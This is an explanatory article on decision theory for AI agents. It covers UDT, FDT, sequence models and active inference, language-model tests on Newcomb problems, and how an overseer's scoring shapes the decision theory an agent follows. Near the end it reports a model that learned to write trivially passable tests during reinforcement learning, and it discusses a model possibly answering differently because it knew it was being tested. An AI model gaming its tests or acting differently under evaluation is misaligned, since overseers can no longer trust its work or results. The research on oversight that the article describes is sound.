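Many researchers who study proof-based agents see them as versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Like other updateless theories, UDT ranks policies without conditioning on what the agent has observed. It evaluates each policy by supposing that the agent's algorithm outputs that policy everywhere the algorithm runs.

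Soares and Fallenstein show why the first part matters. An agent has invested in a company that has a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay.

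After receiving the message, the agent can infer that paying means losing $100 million and refusing means losing $150 million. An EDT agent and an agent that follows subjective implication decision theory therefore both pay. But the payment doesn't prevent a scandal. A policy of paying costs 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, because the researcher nearly always sends the message to an agent with that policy. A policy of refusing costs an average of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. Reasoning by logical implication therefore doesn't make an agent updateless unless the agent also chooses among policies.

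Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm, proof-based UDT, chooses a policy by proving what outcome it leads to. In one of their examples, a researcher has a computer virus that would cost the agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only after concluding from the agent's code that it will pay. The agent can lose nothing, $100 million or $150 million. The algorithm first looks for a proof that some policy leads to the best outcome, losing nothing. It finds no such proof for paying, because the researcher would then release the virus, but it finds one for refusing, so it refuses. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released would pay.

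Functional decision theory (FDT) uses probabilities instead of proofs. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives a version that chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σ U(o) · P("Q = π" ▷ o)

where Q is the agent's algorithm and the sum runs over the outcomes o. The expression P("Q = π" ▷ o) is the probability of o on the supposition that, as a matter of logic, Q outputs π. The agent then does whatever π prescribes for its actual observation. This version of FDT is therefore updateless too.

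The symbol ▷ has no complete definition. Arbital treats proof search and timeless decision theory as two ways to calculate it that each work only in some cases. A proof-based agent that chooses policies implements UDT in the strong sense, but only in worlds where it can prove what each policy leads to. The original LessWrong agent chooses single acts, and matches UDT in Newcomb's problem because it has nothing to observe there.

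UDT can also do badly against simpler opponents. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Its better predictions cost it money, because the person's choice didn't depend on working out what the agent would do.

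### What "if I did otherwise" means for a fixed program

If a program outputs 1, it is mathematically impossible for it to output 2. FDT nevertheless requires an agent to consider what would happen if it did. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the theory's supporters don't explain how to calculate the probability of anything on the supposition of a mathematical falsehood. He also doubts that the supposition needs to be a falsehood.

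Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that their algorithm can't be trusted to say what another program should have done. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", although "Med" would lead to a better outcome and "High" to the best one. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output "Med", so it also proves that outputting "Med" leads to the best outcome. The algorithm may therefore return "Med" as the best policy for this program. It avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself, because a proof that it won't choose a policy would make it choose that policy. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a simple program should have done, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

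One reply is that the agent can compare outcomes even if some of them are impossible. *Controlling Constant Programs* observes that the agent normally can't derive a contradiction from assuming it takes an act that it won't take, so each act's consequences look to it like a consistent possible world. This explains how the agent can make the comparison, but not why the comparison should be right.

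Arbital argues that every decision theory has to imagine things that don't happen. No world exists in which the agent acts differently, so a rule for imagining one isn't false just because it differs from the causal rule. It also seems more reasonable to imagine all copies of an algorithm changing together than one changing alone, just as someone who supposes that 91 is prime should at least treat it as prime every time.

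Arbital proposes one factual test, that an agent should correctly predict the outcome of the act it actually takes. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. If two thirds of people take one box, a CDT agent that hasn't yet predicted its own choice expects about $667,667 from taking both (2/3 × $1,000,000 + $1,000). It then takes both and, with a reliable predictor, gets $1,000.

The test counts against CDT, but it doesn't show how an agent should imagine the acts it doesn't take. An agent that takes the $5 because of a spurious proof still passes the test, because it correctly predicted that taking the $5 would pay $5. Its only bad prediction is about taking the $10, and that prediction is true in the logic the agent uses.

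## Sequence models and planning by inference

Unlike a proof-based agent, which works out what each act would lead to before it chooses one, a sequence model can act without comparing acts. Developers train such a model to predict the next item in a record from the items before it. The best-known kind is the language model, which predicts the next piece of a text. If the records include somebody's acts, the model's predictions of the next act can serve as choices.

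There are three common ways to get an act from a sequence model:

- Imitation: the model draws an act from P(act | history), its prediction of what the people or machines in the records would do next.
- Return conditioning: the user adds a target for the total reward, called the return, and the model draws from P(act | history, return).
- Planning by inference: the user adds the statement that things turned out well, as if someone had observed it, and the model draws from P(act | history, success).

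None of these formulas requires the model to pick the act with the highest expected utility. The model's performance depends on the records and on the condition the user adds.

### Imitation and self-delusion

An imitator reproduces the frequencies in its data. It doesn't apply a decision theory, though the people it copies may have followed one. If 70% of the recorded couriers took route B in the delivery problem, the model takes route B 70% of the time, whatever the payoffs are. A model that imitated the philosophers in the 2009 survey, excluding those who chose neither answer, would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem about 60% of the time.

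Copying people works badly when they acted on information the model lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

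1. In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.
2. The model takes the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1.
3. It adds this act to its history and predicts what it will find. The expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so the model infers that the prize is there now.

Let θ be the location of the prize. The model's prediction is

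P(prize | box 1) = Σ P(prize | θ, box 1) · P(θ | box 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

If the model had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain. Treating the act as an intervention leaves the probability of each location at one half:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, box 1) · P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion. EDT and CDT use these formulas, but EDT isn't really the cause of the mistake. The model goes wrong because it treats its own act as if the informed expert had chosen it. An EDT agent that knew it had picked at random would condition on that fact too, and would also arrive at one half.

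The two boxes are equally good under either formula, so the delusion matters only if the agent has another option. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the frog −1, and walking away 0.5. An agent that uses the conditional probability assigns a value of 1 to opening a box, so it opens one. On average it gets 0, so it would have done better to walk away.

When a sequence model makes repeated choices, it wrongly uses each act as evidence when choosing the next. Ortega and colleagues simulated a five-armed gambling machine whose best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in their model knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

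Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is an ordinary arm than if it is the best one, but the expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds of arm 3 against each other arm, and its probability of being the best rises from 1/5 to 1/3. The imitator is therefore more likely to pull the same arm again after losing. If it didn't treat its own pull as evidence, the probability would fall to 1/13.

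When the model conditioned on its own acts, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs of twenty pulls. In three other runs, it treated its acts as interventions, tried more arms and ended up pulling the best one most of the time. Six short runs are only a demonstration, but the calculation above explains the pattern.

### Treating past acts as interventions

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to draw the next act from

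P(next act | do(past acts), past observations).

The agent updates its beliefs about the hidden fact using only its observations. It then draws one value of the hidden fact from those beliefs and does what the expert would do if that value were correct. This is Thompson sampling, an established method for choosing between options while learning about them.

A neural network trained on text or recordings has no built-in distinction between conditioning and intervening, so it has to learn the difference. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model predicts an expert's act and then samples its own, which is added to the history. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and training adjusts the model's prediction towards that. Because the model chose the acts in the history without knowing the hidden fact that the expert knows, it learns that those acts aren't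 evidence about that fact.

This requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and can respond to situations the model creates. Fixed recordings aren't enough, because if the model opens box 1 where the recorded expert opened box 2, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

The error vanishes in some cases without any remedy:

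- The model can see everything that the expert acted on. Conditioning and intervening then give the same prediction, as they do for a planner that observes the whole state.
- The observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact. A camera view of a road, for example, may show nearly everything the recorded driver reacted to.
- The hidden fact comes after the act and depends on it. If someone put the prize in whichever box the agent picked, the agent would be right to expect it there.

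A language model's own words become part of the text it continues. People often have reasons for what they write that don't appear on the page, so a model trained on their writing may treat its own guess as if someone with knowledge of the matter had written it. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. They expect the effect to be small when the user's text settles the question and large when that text is ambiguous.

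The remedy makes a model's predictions causal, just as control engineers make theirs causal by treating the act as an index. A planner that used the corrected predictions would therefore take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Asking for a high return

The Decision Transformer (2021) is the best-known model that conditions on return. The user chooses a target, the model predicts an act, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. In the delivery problem, a target of 18 becomes 20 after the trip gives a reward of −2. The method doesn't require a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small, simple network with the same kind of target matches the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of movement tasks.

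The method works when acts have predictable results, because an act that once led to a high return will do so again. When chance is involved, a high return in the records may have been due to luck. The survey describes the resulting policy as favouring acts whose returns have a high upper tail instead of a high average.

The delivery problem shows how much the model's choice depends on the target. Suppose half the records are of route A and half are of route B. The table gives the model's choice when route B delivers 95% of the time, as before, and when it delivers only 1% of the time, which makes route B worth −1.8 on average.

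| Target | B delivers 95% of the time | B delivers 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 18 | always B | always B |
| At least 10 | B 49% of the time | B 1% of the time |
| Exactly 10 | always A | always A |
| For comparison: expected utility | always B | always A |

With a target of 18, the model would choose route B even if B almost always failed, because every record with a return of 18 comes from B. Asking for the highest return in the data therefore amounts to maximax. With a target of 10, the model chooses route A, even though B usually returns more, because B never returns exactly 10.

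Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this on tasks that involve chance. In a gambling task with three acts, one act always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The records contain each act equally often, so among those with a return of 1, two thirds are of the safe act and one third are of this gamble. A model with a target of 1 chooses the acts in those proportions and averages 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3 = −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

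The other two tasks were Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. Paster and colleagues compared return conditioning with CQL, a method that estimates the average value of each act, and with their own method, ESPER. The best possible average score on every task is 1.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
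| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER sorts the records into groups that don't depend on luck, then conditions on a group's average return instead of a single record's return. In the gambling task, each group could contain the records of one act. Conditioning on the highest average then selects the safe act, as maximising expected utility would. Return conditioning beat CQL at Connect Four, so it isn't always the worse method when chance affects outcomes.

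Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out what a model optimises when it imitates only successful records. Let π₀(a) be the share of act a in the records, Q(a) the chance of success after it, and V the overall chance of success. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the act is

π₊(a) = π₀(a) · Q(a) / V.

Each act becomes more common in proportion to its chance of success. In Russo's example, two arms of a gambling machine succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the records contain each equally often. The model then pulls the better arm only 50.5% of the time, which raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would raise it to 0.505, an improvement one hundred times as large.

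Russo proves that this rule never lowers the chance of success and that, to a first approximation, it raises that chance as much as possible within a certain distance of past behaviour. The guarantee does not cover the average return, which can fall. When route B delivers only 1% of the time and success means a return of 18, the model raises its chance of success from 0.5% to 1%, but its average return falls from 4.1 to −1.8. Russo warns that setting a threshold for the return can lead a model away from its true objective in this way.

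Russo's proof also assumes that the result depends only on the act and the state the model observes. The smoking gene breaks this assumption. With the earlier figures, 40% of people smoke and 30% get cancer, but only 23% of those without cancer smoke. A model that conditions on "no cancer" therefore smokes 23% of the time instead of 40%, although its chance of cancer doesn't change. Like EDT, it responds to a correlation that its act can't influence, but it doesn't rule out smoking as EDT does, because some people without cancer smoke.

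### Newcomb's problem for a return-conditioned model

In a hypothetical version of Newcomb's problem, a model learns from records of many people who faced the two boxes. Half of them took one box and half took both, and the predictor was correct for 90% of each group.

| Choice | Forecast | Share of records | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | right | 45% | $1,000,000 |
| One box | wrong | 5% | $0 |
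| Both boxes | right | 45% | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | wrong | 5% | $1,001,000 |

If the user asks for at least $1,000,000, the first and last rows qualify, and the model takes one box with probability 45/(45 + 5), or 90%. If the user asks for exactly $1,001,000, only the last row qualifies, and the model always takes both boxes. If the user asks for exactly $1,000,000, it always takes one box. If the user asks for at least $1,000, it takes one box 47% of the time.

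With these probabilities, EDT always takes one box and CDT always takes both. The return-conditioned model can do either, or choose at random, depending on the target, so its rule is neither EDT nor CDT.

Its choice also depends on how common each act is in the records. If only one person in a hundred had taken one box, the model would take one box 8% of the time when given a target of at least $1,000,000. EDT would still take one box, because it compares the average return of each act, regardless of how many people chose that act. If ESPER grouped the records by act, it would do the same calculation.

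Setting a higher target can make the model earn less. Suppose the predictor is also right 90% of the time about the model's own choices. With a target of at least $1,000,000, the model earns an average of 0.9 × $900,000 + 0.1 × $101,000 = $820,100. With a target of $1,001,000, it always takes both boxes and earns an average of $101,000.

### Treating success as an observation

Planning by inference applies the same idea to a model with explicit probabilities, such as a planner's transition model. Its appeal is that a program that draws conclusions from evidence can then also make plans. The user enters "success" as evidence, and the program infers which acts probably preceded it.

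When outcomes are better or worse to different degrees, the designer has to decide how likely each one is to count as a success. The simplest method is to rescale utility to run from 0 to 1 and use it as the probability of success. The result is

P(a | success) ∝ P(a) · EU(a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", P(a) is the probability of the act before conditioning, and EU(a) is its expected utility on the new scale. In the delivery problem, the worst outcome, −2, becomes 0 and the best, 18, becomes 1. Route A is then worth 0.6 and route B 0.95. If the two routes start out equally likely, the planner takes B with probability 0.95/1.55, or 61%.

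This planner is more likely to choose the right route, but its choice is still random. A designer can reduce the randomness by using the resulting probabilities as the new starting point and conditioning on success again. Each round multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.6, so after ten rounds they are about 99 to 1 in favour of B. With enough rounds, the planner almost always chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

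Another common method makes the probability of success proportional to e^U, where U is the original utility. The planner then weights each act by the average of e^U over its outcomes, which makes it optimistic about risky acts. The odds in favour of route B are 0.95 × e¹⁸ to e¹⁰, or about 2,800 to 1. If B delivered only 1% of the time, the odds would still be about 30 to 1. A becomes the more likely choice only when B's chance of success falls below about one in 3,000, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would switch to A at 0.6.

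The e^U weights rank actions in the same order as the risk-seeking exponential utility function with β = −1. The random chooser in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* avoids this risk-seeking because it averages the rewards before applying the exponential.

The optimism arises because conditioning on success changes the planner's beliefs about chance as well as about its act. When it assumes success, it also assumes that the parcel arrived, and in a long plan it may assume good luck at every step. Russo writes that a model that imitates successful acts "cannot re-create the luck" that went with them.

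Ortega and colleagues make a related objection. They treat choosing a goal as an act, so in their view the goal isn't evidence about the world, but the planner conditions on it as if it were. In Newcomb's problem, a model that conditions on getting at least $1,000,000 infers, before it chooses, that the closed box is full.

### Active inference

Active inference is a neuroscience theory of perception and behaviour that some researchers also use to build planners. It describes what an agent wants as a probability distribution in which the agent treats preferred states as likely. The agent then looks for plans whose predicted results fit that distribution and that also provide information.

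The score of a plan u is its expected free energy, G(u), and lower is better. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, define it as

G(u) = E[ log( q(x | u) / p̂(x) ) ] + E[ log( 1 / q(y | x) ) ] + E[ log( q(θ | x) / q(θ | y, x) ) ]

Here x is the future states, y the observations, and θ the parameters of the agent's model that it doesn't know yet. The agent's predictions are q, its preferences are p̂, and E is the average over everything the agent expects under the plan. The terms, in order, are:

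- Risk, the distance between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers.
- Ambiguity, how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. A plan that takes a robot somewhere its sensors work badly has high ambiguity.
- Novelty, which is zero or negative. It is minus the amount the agent expects to learn about θ, so a plan that teaches the agent more gets a lower score.

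A second version of the formula makes the comparison with expected utility easier. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, write it, leaving out unknown parameters, as

G(a) = −(expected information gain about states) − E[ln T(o)]

where a is the plan and T(o) is the preferred probability of observation o. Suppose every plan gives the same information gain and T doesn't depend on the plan. The plan with the lowest G is then the one with the highest average of ln T(o). This is expected-utility maximisation with ln T(o) as the utility function. A designer who starts with a utility function U can set T proportional to e^U.

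Plans often differ in how much information they give, as the two routes in the delivery problem do. Route A always has the same result, so the agent learns nothing from seeing it. Route B has two possible results, and finding out which one occurred counts as information worth about 0.2 on this scale. This raises Route B's advantage from 7 to 7.2. The agent would therefore switch to A only if B's chance of success fell below about 0.566, instead of 0.6. Between those values, it takes B even though A has the higher expected utility.

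This preference for uncertain results breaks the independence axiom. If two outcomes are equally good, the agent values a coin toss between them log 2 (about 0.69) more than getting either for certain.

Expected-utility maximisers also value information, but only if it could change a later choice. The opinion poll in Rao and Georgeff's example was worth taking because the politician would act on the result. An active inference agent would also value a poll whose result couldn't affect its actions.

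De Vries and colleagues list some special cases of the formula. Without ambiguity and novelty, it becomes KL control, in which the agent tries to match its preferred distribution over states. KL control amounts to maximizing expected utility only if the plans are equally predictable. Without risk, the formula becomes a method for designing the most informative experiments.

The main result of de Vries and colleagues is that an agent can do this kind of planning with a standard inference method. They add preferences and further terms that reward information to the agent's model, and then minimise a single quantity, variational free energy. The resulting probability of each plan is

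q(u) ∝ exp( −P(u) − G(u) − B(u) ),

where P(u) is higher for plans the agent was less likely to adopt beforehand, and B(u) is a cost that comes from simplifying the calculation. The agent draws its plan from this distribution. If P and B are the same for both routes, the odds in the delivery problem are about 1,340 to 1 in favour of B. To maximise expected utility, the agent would have to take the most probable plan every time, as well as meeting the conditions on information and preferences.

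De Vries and colleagues chose the extra terms to produce the formula for G, and these terms depend on predictions the agent is still calculating. Their result shows how to build such an agent but gives little independent reason to value information for its own sake.

The formula for G isn't settled either. Champion and colleagues compare four versions from the literature and try to derive them all from one definition. All four follow from a definition based on risk over observations, but only if the agent's preferences fit its sensors. For example, if a door sensor is right 90% of the time, the agent can't have a preferred probability above 0.9 for the reading "open", because even a door that is always open gives that reading only 90% of the time. Champion and colleagues also find no rigorous justification for this definition. A definition based on risk over states has a justification, but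 only two of the four versions follow from it.

In Newcomb's problem, both acts reveal what was in the closed box, so they give the same information. As with the probabilistic planners, the choice then depends on whether the modeller lets the probability that the box is full vary with the plan.

### Tests of language models on Newcomb-like questions

Language models are first trained to predict text, but the models in the following tests were also trained with reinforcement learning. Their answers therefore don't show what text prediction alone would produce.

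In 2024, Oesterheld and others published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Its current version, DTBench, has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability, such as working out what CDT would recommend in a given case, and have correct answers. A second expert checked every answer, and random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box, and have no agreed answer.

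The best models now answer nearly all the capability questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, so confusion about the theories can't explain much of what such a model recommends.

Models that score higher on capability also give answers to the attitude questions that agree more with EDT. The 2024 study found this correlation, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same for newer models. Capability and agreement with EDT both rose when the models used more computation on each answer.

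Apparent agreement with EDT may be agreement with functional decision theory (FDT), which gives the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend.

| What Mythos 5 concluded about FDT | Transcripts | Chose FDT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with EDT, not CDT | 90 | 90 |
| Agrees with CDT, not EDT | 12 | 10 |

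The 12 cases in the second row are the informative ones, and in 10 of them the model's answer went against EDT. But the model itself classified the cases, because no expert has labelled the questions with FDT's answers.

One of these transcripts also shows how a stated view can differ from a preference. Mythos 5 was asked about the case of the researcher who sends a message about a possible scandal, in which EDT pays and FDT refuses. It refused to pay, but it also identified the paper the problem came from, recalled that the paper argues for refusing, and wrote that the expected answer was "No". It may have been reporting the answer it thought was expected. Anthropic notes that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected the result.

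A model's choices in games are better evidence of which decision theory it follows than its opinions about those games, although in most experiments its only information about the other player comes from the prompt. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. They found that models cooperate with copies of themselves because the models infer that a copy's behaviour is correlated with their own. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose behaviour was equally correlated with theirs.

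This result is hard to reconcile with CDT, because a CDT agent defects in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma however strong the correlation is. It is consistent with both EDT and FDT. General kindness wouldn't explain it, since a kind player has no reason to care about correlation. Cuhel and colleagues also found large differences between models, so the result may not hold for every model.

Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning should push models towards CDT, because many of its algorithms favour acts that cause high reward. The trend on the attitude questions is away from CDT, but this doesn't refute the argument. Training may rarely include situations in which the two theories recommend different acts, and a model can learn from writing about Newcomb's problem to recommend taking one box.

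## Which decision theory governs an agent scored by an overseer

Whether reinforcement learning pushes a model towards CDT depends partly on how the reward is computed. The reward can be a measurement, such as the money an agent has made, or an estimate of how much good an act did. That estimate requires probabilities for the act's consequences, and whoever supplies them must either condition on the act or treat it as an intervention. The reward may therefore reflect a decision theory before the agent starts to maximise it.

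### Agents that seek approval

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents that seek approval instead of pursuing goals. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the idea with an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible act after considering it at length, then takes the act with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings.

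Arthur takes an act only if it looks good to both him and Hugh. At chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. But the designers commit to less. A goal-directed AI might never correct a bad choice of goals or decision theory, whereas Arthur would do whatever Hugh approved of when the question came up. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* also counts it as an advantage that designers needn't settle on one formulation of decision theory.

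Oesterheld built a model that shows when an overseer really does have this control. It has five parts:

- A is the agent's act.
- H is the history of the world, including whatever influenced the act and whatever the act influences.
- O is what the overseer observes of that history.
- K is extra information about how to compute the reward that only the overseer has, such as human values that nobody could write into the agent's program.
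- R is the reward, which is the overseer's estimate of the utility U of the history.

An evidential overseer computes the reward as E[U | k, a, o], where E is the average and the lowercase letters are the actual values of K, A and O. A causal overseer computes it as E[U | k, do(a), o]. The agent then picks the act with the highest expected reward, computed as either E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)]. The overseer and the agent can therefore follow different decision theories.

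### What the overseer looks at

Oesterheld found that the overseer's source of information determines whether the agent's or the overseer's decision theory governs the agent's choices. The agent's theory governs when the overseer judges by the outcome, having seen so much of the world that knowing the act wouldn't change the estimate of U. The overseer's theory governs when the overseer judges by the act and knows nothing about how things turned out except what the act implies.

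| Overseer judges by | Agent | Overseer | The pair acts like |
|---|---|---|---|
| outcome | CDT | EDT | CDT |
| outcome | CDT | CDT | CDT |
| outcome | EDT | EDT | EDT |
| outcome | EDT | CDT | EDT |
| act | CDT | EDT | EDT |
| act | CDT | CDT | CDT |
| act | EDT | EDT | EDT |
| act | EDT | CDT | CDT |

The proofs rely on the law of total expectation, which states that the average of someone's future estimates equals their present estimate. In the delivery problem, route B is worth 17 on average. An overseer who later learns whether the parcel arrived will value the route at either 18 or −2, and the average of these estimates is also 17 (0.95 × 18 + 0.05 × (−2)). The law holds for any probability distribution, including one produced by an intervention.

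Consider first a causal agent with an evidential overseer who judges by the outcome. The sums run over the values of K and O.

1. E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(k, o | do(a)) · E[U | k, a, o]. The agent averages the rewards that the overseer might give.
2. This equals Σ P(k, o | do(a)) · E[U | k, o]. Here the independence assumption comes in, since the act adds nothing to what the overseer has observed.
3. This equals Σ P(k, o | do(a)) · E[U | k, do(a), o]. It uses a matching assumption, that intervening on the act adds nothing either.
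4. This equals E[U | do(a)], by the law of total expectation.

The agent ends up ranking acts by their causal expected utility, although the overseer never computed it.

Now take an evidential agent with a causal overseer who judges by the act.

1. E[R | a] = Σ P(k | a) · E[U | k, do(a)]. There is no observation to average over.
2. This equals Σ P(k) · E[U | k, do(a)], because the overseer's extra information is independent of the act.
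3. This equals Σ P(k | do(a)) · E[U | k, do(a)], for the same reason.
4. This equals E[U | do(a)], again by the law of total expectation.

The answer would be the same if the agent in this second case were causal. The reward now depends only on the act and on K, so no hidden fact influences both the act and the reward, and E[R | do(a)] equals E[R | a]. EDT and CDT therefore agree on which act has the highest expected score.

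The two independence assumptions in the first proof are separate. Suppose the overseer observes nothing and the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 50.05% of the time. Both choices then have an evidential expected utility of $500,500, so learning which choice the agent made doesn't change an evidential estimate. A causal estimate is still $1,000 higher for taking both boxes.

### Newcomb's problem with and without a visible payout

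Oesterheld illustrates the result with two versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 90% of the time. In one version, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent has made. An overseer of either kind who sees $1,001,000 gives a reward of 1,001,000, so the agent's reward is in effect the money it makes. An EDT agent therefore takes one box and a CDT agent takes both, as they would without an overseer.

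In the other version, someone invests the money out of the overseer's sight in whatever the utility function values, and the overseer learns only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. Even a CDT agent takes one box here, because its choice causes the reward. A causal overseer who thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty scores the two choices at 500,000 and 501,000, so CDT and EDT agents both take two boxes.

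Real overseers often see part of what happened, a case that Oesterheld's two extremes leave out. Suppose the overseer sees the money with probability q and otherwise knows only the act. For a causal agent with an evidential overseer, taking one box loses $1,000 when the money is visible and gains $799,000 when it isn't, so the agent takes one box unless q is above 799/800. An evidential agent with a causal overseer takes one box if q is above 1/800. For almost all values of q, then, a mixed pair does what EDT recommends, whichever member is evidential. This is because the two choices differ in value by $799,000 under EDT and only $1,000 under CDT. In a problem with different payoffs, the difference could be larger under CDT, and a mixed pair would then mostly follow CDT.

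### The premises

The result rests on several assumptions.

- The agent makes one decision, although that decision can be the choice of a policy. Over several steps EDT splits into the action-evidential and policy-evidential versions that Everitt and colleagues describe, and these can disagree, so "the overseer uses EDT" no longer picks out one rule.
- The agent has already learned a model of the world, and knows what the overseer will look at.
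- The overseer knows everything that the agent knows.
- Both of them compute expected utilities.
- Facts are correlated only through causes. Exact copies of an agent break this premise unless the causal graph has a node for their shared algorithm.

What the overseer knows matters most when it cannot see the payout. If the agent knows that the predictor is 90% accurate but an evidential overseer thinks the predictor tosses a fair coin, the overseer scores taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000. An evidential agent then takes both boxes, even though EDT recommends taking one given what the agent knows.

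Arbital gives an example of an overseer who breaks the expected-utility premise. Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best act and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses, however terrible a collapse would be. The ratings need to reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. For instance, if Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −1,000 for a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of −9.01 and Arthur takes the detour.

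Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the theory of learning agents, rejects the premise that the agent already has its model. In the discussion of *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Kosoy argues that learning a model can't be separated from using it to choose actions, because a type of model is meaningful only together with a way to learn it. An agent told that a predictor is 90% accurate must have got that figure somehow, and the way it did may affect what it believes its actions bring about.

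### The causal overseer's dilemma

If an overseer who believes in CDT cannot see the payout, accurate scores will train the agent to take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. Although CDT and EDT disagree about how to choose, they agree about what to believe after the choice. Once the agent has taken both boxes, a causal overseer, like an evidential one, thinks that the closed box is probably empty and that the agent made $101,000 on average. The accurate scores are therefore 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two.

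The alternative is to score by intervention, which gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two. The agent then chooses as the overseer wants, but the scores underestimate the utility achieved by taking one box by 400,000 and overestimate that of taking two by the same amount. Oesterheld thinks such an overseer might well accept the false estimates, since the purpose of the scores is arguably to get the agent to choose correctly. An evidential overseer doesn't face this dilemma, because accurate scores already lead to the choice EDT recommends.

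### When to assign the score

Oesterheld advises that if designers want to leave questions of decision theory to the overseer, the overseer should assign the score before observing anything new about the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer looks at both the act and the world, the designers have to give the agent and the overseer the same decision theory.

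This advice qualifies Christiano's claim that approval-directed agents avoid locking in a decision theory. The claim holds if the overseer judges by the act itself, and Oesterheld reports that Christiano considers this essential to the idea. But Arbital's description lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources the overseer, Hugh, might use. If Hugh rated acts with full knowledge of how they turned out, he would leave the decision theory to the agent, Arthur.

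*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method from Google DeepMind that follows a similar rule for a different reason. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with all the rewards that come later, so an agent can learn plans that nobody understands. MONA credits a step only with its immediate reward and an approval score, which is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The forecast must not depend on what happened next.

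In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With MONA it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. When the researchers let the approval depend on outcomes, reward hacking over several steps could occur again. An agent trained with MONA also won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise, and the researchers don't recommend the method for present-day systems.

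According to Oesterheld's result, the approval part of such a reward reflects the overseer's decision theory. The immediate reward may still come from the environment, so designers who wanted the overseer to settle these questions would have to check the immediate reward too.

### What reinforcement learners converge to

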